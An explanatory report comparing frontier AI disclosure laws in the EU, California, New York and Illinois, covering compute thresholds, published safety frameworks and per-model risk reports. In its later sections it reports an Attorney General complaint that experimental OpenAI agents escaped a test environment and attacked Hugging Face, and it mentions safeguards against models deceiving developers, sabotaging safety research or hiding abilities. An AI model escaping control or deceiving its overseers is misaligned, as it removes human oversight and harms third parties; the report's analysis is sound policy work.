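# Transparency and disclosure obligations for closed frontier AI models in the United States and the European Union

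## Which models and companies the disclosure laws cover

Transparency and disclosure laws for frontier AI models require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI to publish, or give to a public authority, information about what their models can do, how they test them for severe risks and what has gone wrong with them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since 2024. The four laws differ in detail, but each defines which models it covers mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

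Most of the leading models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself and lets outsiders use the model only through its own services, such as a chat application or an interface for other companies' software. The weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how an input becomes an output. Customers and researchers can send the model prompts and study the replies, but they cannot inspect the weights, remove the safeguards to see what the model would do without them, or examine the versions and test results that the developer has withheld. On many of the questions that matter to a regulator, outsiders therefore have only the information that the developer provides.

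According to the findings in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the major companies had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice before any law required it, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

At the frontier, disclosure laws are hardly stricter for closed models than for open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, set out in *Article 53* in the European Commission's online text, frees a provider from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on its model. To qualify, the provider must license the model for free use, modification and distribution and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. But the exemption does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's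 category for the most capable ones, and it never removes the duty to publish a summary of the training data. That duty remains because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind a model, as *Recital 104* in the Commission's text explains.

The state laws have no open-source exemption. In California, a developer must report on a model when it deploys the model, which includes giving someone a copy to modify as well as letting customers use it remotely. Whether a model is open or closed therefore affects who can check a disclosure more than who must make one. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open model against its developer's claims, but the developer of a closed model largely chooses who can test it.

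### From the AI Act to the Illinois Act

The EU legislated first. Its AI Act, which regulates many kinds of AI system, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models has applied to providers since 2 August 2025. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Only the European Commission can enforce the chapter, and it could not do so until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

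California's law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in September 2024 of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have gone well beyond disclosure. Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to propose something workable. Their final report, of 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". Three weeks later Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was extending a narrower bill, SB 53, along the lines of the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

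*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the clearest account of what "trust, but verify" means in practice. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence now for better rules later. The report is sympathetic to this approach (Cuéllar is one of the co-authors), but even it treats which companies to cover as an open question in carrying out the law.

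New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only with agreed changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final version omitted the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The March 2026 rewrite replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test, cut the maximum penalties and delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

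Illinois became the third state to enact a disclosure law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have another year before they must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, describes an "emerging patchwork". The first description better fits the rules on who is covered, because the thresholds are now the same. The second fits the deadlines and the list of offices to which a company must write, which differ by state.

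| Law | Signed or in force | Duties begin | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | AI Office; businesses that build on the model; the public, for the training-data summary |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | The public; Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services |
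| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; rewritten March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | The public; the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General |

Any of the state laws could also give way to a federal statute that overrides it.

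### Computing power and revenue

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good outputs) or other material modification. An older model can therefore become a frontier model if its developer keeps training it. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

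A developer's obligations then depend on its revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI counts too, so a small laboratory inside a big retailer would qualify. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and summarize their risk assessments, while smaller ones must do little more than provide a short factual report on each model and notice of certain incidents.

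New York's RAISE Act has two limits that California's SB 53 lacks. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no academic exemption and no express limit to developers based in California, so it may reach companies elsewhere. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes public bodies because a developer must be a "person", a term defined to include only individuals and nongovernmental organizations.

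The EU uses two lower thresholds. For the broad class of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations used in training, for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. The threshold is a proxy for the ability to do many different tasks well, which is harder to measure. A model that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose even if it were trained with 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model could count even if it were below the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

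A model belongs to the AI Act's upper tier, systemic-risk models, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps this threshold and requires the Commission to update it when technical progress makes that necessary.

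The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand, and the notice can arrive before the model exists. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

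The provider may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because it has safeguards. A provider can, however, point to weak benchmark results. The standard for "most advanced" also rises as the field advances, so a model that would have been at the frontier in one year might fall outside the category in a later one.

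The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. No state law includes a comparable power. In California, the Department of Technology instead reviews the definitions each year and recommends whether to change them, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to make any change.

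### Two models on either side of the line

A common rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (2×10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 2×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 1.8×10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but well below the three states' threshold of 10^26. A developer that offers this model in the EU must therefore meet all the systemic-risk duties there, but has no duties for this model under the three states' laws.

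Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations, which exceeds the compute threshold in each of these laws.

The estimate depends on the model's design. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model activated a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would drop to 1.2×10^25 operations and the state laws would no longer cover it. Later training raises the total. A developer that spent 9×10^25 operations on the initial run and another 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning would end at 1.05×10^26, just over the threshold.

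The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily from figures they already have. Outsiders usually lack those figures. If the developer of a closed model publishes neither its parameter count nor its training token count, nobody else can tell with any confidence whether a model near the compute threshold falls under the law. California's legislature evidently recognized this problem, since it instructed the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

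### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Compute determines which models the laws cover. The United States and the European Union differ more on what developers of those models must look for.

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including merely storing it, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

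- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

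Some serious harms fall outside the definition. Ten separate incidents that each injured 30 people would not qualify, however similar they were. As worded, the definition also excludes a cyberattack in which human criminals directed a model at every step, because the second item requires an absence of human oversight. The same damage would count only if the model escaped someone's control or helped with a weapon.

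The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security, to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that use the model. Large-scale discrimination and a weapons risk could both meet this description, but only the weapons risk fits the American definition. The EU definition is broader but vaguer, since it includes no casualty figure or sum of money. A developer can check whether a scenario involves 50 casualties, but must judge what counts as a significant effect on society.

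In the EU, a provider can avoid the upper tier by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The US state laws apply a compute threshold regardless of risk, so a developer cannot get an exemption by proving that a model trained with 10^26 operations is harmless, and a dangerous model trained with 5×10^25 operations remains outside the law.

### Hard cases

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, often to get similar performance at lower cost. The smaller model may need little compute of its own, so a company could use distillation to avoid a compute threshold. The Commission has largely prevented this for companies that distil their own models. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large initial training run, and treats anything the same provider develops from that run as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations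 for general purpose AI models* (2025), published by the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants stay in the general-purpose category if the larger originals qualified.

Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Most fine-tuning will use less than that.

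The state laws have no express rule on distillation. A developer must count the compute used for the original training run and for any "material modifications" it makes to an earlier foundation model. One could argue equally well that a distilled model is such a modification or that it is a new model with its own, much smaller compute total. Until a court or state agency settles the question, a developer has a plausible reason not to publish a separate report on a capable distilled model.

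A start-up that has little revenue but trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one. It must publish the short factual report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it need not publish a safety framework or any summary of its risk assessments. The Act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not be fined under the Act for breaching even these lighter duties. The engrossed Illinois text has the same gap. California's legislature justified the revenue test by its wish to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company that has trained a model of this size is not behind the frontier, whatever its sales. Investors can fund a very large training run long before a company has much revenue. The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk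 status, so the same start-up would have the full set of duties there.

The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world, but only if it places the model on the EU market, which includes supplying it through an interface or inside the provider's own product. A company can therefore generally avoid the Act by not offering its model in the EU, though some cases are unclear. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, argues that the Act may also apply to a model sold only outside Europe if another company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. No authority has confirmed this reading. The EU's exception for models that a company uses only internally does not extend to systemic-risk models.

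*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

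The same study found no publicly released model that the companies delayed in Europe or withheld from it in the first five months of 2026. But several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, went only to selected organizations. In California, a restricted release like this still counts as deployment and requires a transparency report, unless the recipients have the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Under the AI Act, supplying a model commercially to even one customer in the EU appears to meet the definition of placing it on the market, while releasing it only to American organizations would not.

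## Safety frameworks that developers must publish and follow

A safety framework describes how a developer looks for severe risks in its models and what it will do if it finds them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central provision of SB 53, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. These frameworks used to be voluntary, but a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework now breaks California law.

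### The ten matters

The statute lists ten matters that a framework must address. The row on governance below combines three of them.

| Subject | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to those assessments |
| Release decisions | How it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company |
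| Outside assessment | How it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards |
| Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the events that it must report to the state |
| Governance | How it incorporates outside standards and industry best practice; how it updates the framework and decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report; how it makes sure that staff carry out these processes |
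| Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, reports that every policy it studied in August 2024 set capability thresholds, typically the ability to help develop biological weapons or to automate AI research. As a model approached a threshold, the policies called for tighter security around its weights and stronger safeguards on its deployment.

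A developer might write that if a model gives untrained people substantial help in making a known pathogen, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to bypass its filters. That sentence would cover a threshold, a mitigation, a release decision and outside assessment.

But the developer can be less definite than this, because the statute only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each matter and sets no minimum. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company can choose its own standards and methods but must follow the ones it describes.

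### Reviewing and changing a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end without any change. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section does not define "material" or require an official to approve the justification.

The 30-day period leaves it unclear which version of a framework is binding after a developer adopts a change but before it publishes it. For example, a developer could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would meet the publication deadline, but the text does not settle whether it was complying with its framework on 10 March. Treating the published version as binding seems better, since otherwise a company could excuse a breach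 by announcing afterwards that it had already changed the rule.

### Rules that the developer writes for itself

Under SB 53, developers write the safety rules they must follow, whereas in most safety regulation a public authority writes them. A developer that promises outside testing before every release and then skips it has violated the statute, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. If the developer promised only to "consider" outside testing, it can skip the testing as long as it did consider it.

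The statute also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so the section provides no express defence for a developer that fails to follow its own framework because of an honest misreading.

Supporters of letting companies write their own rules cite the companies' expertise, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* does, and the speed at which models change. A test written into law could be obsolete within a year, whereas a company can revise its framework at any time. This approach also had a political advantage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored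 industry practice became law.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered "are basically already doing these things", but companies can abandon voluntary practices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken a commitment in its framework, but it must now do so publicly and give a reason.

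Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that companies that might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them, though it accepts that their expertise should inform those rules. The incentives support ARI's argument. A cautious lawyer will prefer "as appropriate" to a number because a vague commitment is very hard to violate. A developer can also change a threshold that its model is about to cross.

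A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company says the voluntary policy expresses its view of what best practice should be. A breach of that policy is therefore not by itself a breach of the framework, and a change to the policy alone would not appear to trigger the 30-day duty. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents.

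Defenders can reply that publication exposes vagueness, because researchers and journalists can compare companies' wording, and conspicuously empty commitments may damage a developer's reputation. *Trust but Verify* also treats the proper level of detail as a question that California has yet to settle. But the statute gives officials little basis for challenging a vague framework. Although omitting one of the ten matters would breach the statute, the section sets no standard for how thoroughly a framework must cover each one.

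It is also hard to know whether a company has kept its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A federal proposal from August 2026 (ARI, 2026) would let companies keep publishing frameworks but require each one to meet minimum federal standards of adequacy, with independent assurance that the developer met them. This would preserve much of the flexibility that supporters value.

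OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help the company by hindering its competitors.

### New York and Illinois

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York copied its framework requirements from California. They take effect on 1 January 2027. The important difference is that New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, while California gave no agency a similar power. New York might therefore be able to demand more detail without new legislation. The March 2026 rewrite removed the strongest provision of the original RAISE Act, which barred a large developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable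 risk of critical harm.

The framework duty in Illinois begins on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes largely the same framework contents, with the same annual review and 30-day rule. From that date, an outside auditor must also check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which partly addresses ARI's complaint about verification.

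### The framework in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU also lets companies write their own frameworks but specifies the contents in much more detail. Signatories of its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits providers of systemic-risk models to a "state-of-the-art" framework.

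For each systemic risk that it identifies, a signatory must normally define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The framework has to justify the tiers, describe the safeguards that each would require, and estimate when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier that its existing models have reached. It must also explain:

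- at what points in a model's life, such as a given amount of training compute, the company will run lighter tests;
- who in the company is responsible for assessing and reducing risk;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and by what process;
- how the company will update the framework.

The Code requires signatories to use these tiers in deciding whether to proceed with a model. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risks. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it makes release decisions, but does not specify any result that must stop a release. Even under the Code, the company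 initially decides what counts as acceptable.

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk test, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If a company notified the Commission on 1 May and planned a release on 5 June, it would have to confirm the framework by 22 May, and the AI Office might receive its copy only a week before the release.

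The signatory must reassess the framework at least every 12 months after the model reaches the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its adherence to it has become inadequate. The assessment must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. SB 53 does not expressly require such a record. The signatory must send the framework and its updates to the AI Office, but the rule requiring this does not mention the assessment.

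The public receives less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In California, developers publish the framework itself, with permitted redactions.

### How good the published frameworks are

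The most detailed grading of these frameworks was done before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and explained each score. The criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

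These percentages look worse than they are, because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The study also measured written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion. That is three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median was 20%.

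The study also found that most companies made vague promises, using phrases such as "may consider" for major actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and some had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. SB 53's 30-day rule directly addresses the unjustified changes, but not the vague wording or the poorly defined risk tolerance.

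Companies have already tried much of what the EU now asks for. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five of them. This shows that the measures have precedent in the industry, but it is little evidence of whether any one company would meet the whole Code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) concluded that company practices remained below the Code's standard and lacked, among other things, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards.

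The institute's July 2026 edition is more current, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 began to apply. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. In safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek each received an F. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, the five American-owned developers published or updated fuller frameworks, but the index found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

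The grades average the experts' judgments, and each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, so the difference between a C and a C+ means little. The institute also campaigns for stronger regulation of AI. Neither it nor SaferAI scored the frameworks against the ten matters listed in SB 53, and a poor grade is not evidence of a violation.

### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own rules

The first prominent dispute over compliance with a framework under SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas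 Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

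Both the facts and the wording are hard to settle. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

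OpenAI's good faith may not protect it if its reading was wrong, because the statutory exception covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. If the reading was right, a company can leave an important condition out of the plain wording of its framework and supply it on the day of release, which would make the published rules much less useful to anyone trying to hold the company to them.

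In November 2026, the California Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleging that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint concerns July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

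No court has ruled on these allegations. They concern models that OpenAI was still testing, which is the kind of internal use that a framework must address. But the caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, so a court could decide the case without explaining what a developer must do to comply with its own framework.

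## Risk reports on each model, at release and during internal use

A safety framework describes how a developer plans to handle severe risks in general. The developer reports what it found in a particular model in a separate document. In the three states, this is a transparency report, which the developer publishes. In the EU, it is a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office.

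### The state transparency report

Section 22757.12 in California's Business and Professions Code requires a developer to publish the report on its website no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must supply seven facts:

- the address of its website;
- a way for a person to contact it;
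- the model's release date;
- the languages that the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A start-up could list all seven items on one page without disclosing whether anyone had tested the model for danger.

In their reports, large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took for that model under the framework.

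The statute gives the company wide discretion over what its summaries contain. It sets no minimum length and does not require scores, test questions or methods. A developer might write that it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, that the model stayed below the framework's threshold, and that one outside group took part. That sentence would arguably cover three of the four summaries for that risk. The company must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but not what they concluded, and it may report no outside involvement unless it committed to some in its framework. It also has no summary to provide for an assessment that its framework does not call for.

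Under the Act, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a model inside the company indefinitely without publishing a report. Access mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment either. The Act does not define "third party", so a laboratory that belongs to a larger group could argue that its parent company is not one.

The developer also has some control over when a second report is due, because it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The section does not require it to revise a report after release. If researchers discovered a dangerous ability a month later, the original report could stay online unchanged, although a developer that knew its report was wrong might then be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

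New York and Illinois will require comparable reports from 1 January 2027.

### System cards as legal documents

AI companies were publishing system cards, long documents about a model's tests and safeguards, before any state required them. SB 53 lets a developer use a system card instead of writing a separate report, but only if the card contains the information the law requires.

The card now has legal consequences because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to it. This gives companies a reason to check its wording carefully, and perhaps also a reason to make fewer definite claims.

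Letting companies use system cards also means that the required information can be hard to find. Few members of the public will read the cards more patiently than the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews them regularly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and he tries to skip them.

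Some cards also depend on earlier documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment-risk section of Anthropic's November card as a "delta", an account of what has changed. The Code of Practice expressly lets companies refer the AI Office to information the office already has. SB 53 has no such provision and requires the transparency report to contain the summaries.

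### What the AI Office receives

Signatories of the Code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies how they must report the assessment in a Model Report, which is closer to a technical file than to a summary.

The company begins the report by describing the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities, behavioral tendencies and differences from the company's other models. It must list the versions on offer and any differences in their safeguards and risks. It must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse, and supply the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

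The company must then justify its decision to go ahead by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, stating the safety margins it allowed, and identifying the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a company might argue that a model is safe because users can reach it only through filters. That argument would fail if someone stole the weights, so the report should list theft as one of those conditions. The company must also explain how it made the decision and whether anyone outside the company influenced it.

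The company must also provide all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain the tasks, the scoring and, where one exists, the comparison with human performance. It must describe how it elicited the model's abilities, including how hard it tried to get the best performance through prompts, tools or extra training. It must then compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. Officials need this comparison to tell whether a low risk reflects a weak model or strong safeguards.

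For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to check the reported score. If a company reported that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests, for example, they could read some of the replies to see whether any "refusals" still contained useful instructions. But if a problem affected one reply in twenty, there would be about a 77% chance (0.95^5) that none of the five samples showed it.

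The company must describe every safety measure and its limitations, and say which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. It must also attach or link to any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no outside evaluator took part, it must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied. It must also report developments that could change the wider risk, such as a more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning is harder to follow.

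Smaller companies may provide less detail.

### Deadlines and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model reaches the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if it promptly sends an interim report and the office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report needs to include only the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the wider risk. If a company released a model on 1 March 2027, the AI Office might not see the full test results until 22 March, three weeks after the public started using the model.

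A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in the model's abilities. If the signatory is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the altered model. The office gets access to each update within five business days of its confirmation.

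Companies must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include a model that has not changed and one that the company will surpass with a new release within a month. The six-month rule may matter less if companies keep releasing models at the current pace. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and the company announced their successors about ten weeks later, on 9 November.

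### Two different audiences

Transparency reports are public, but a Model Report goes only to the AI Office, and signatories need to publish only a summary of it, on the same terms as for the framework. The Code would also let a company meet its duty by publishing the full report and sending the AI Office a link, but then its competitors could read it too.

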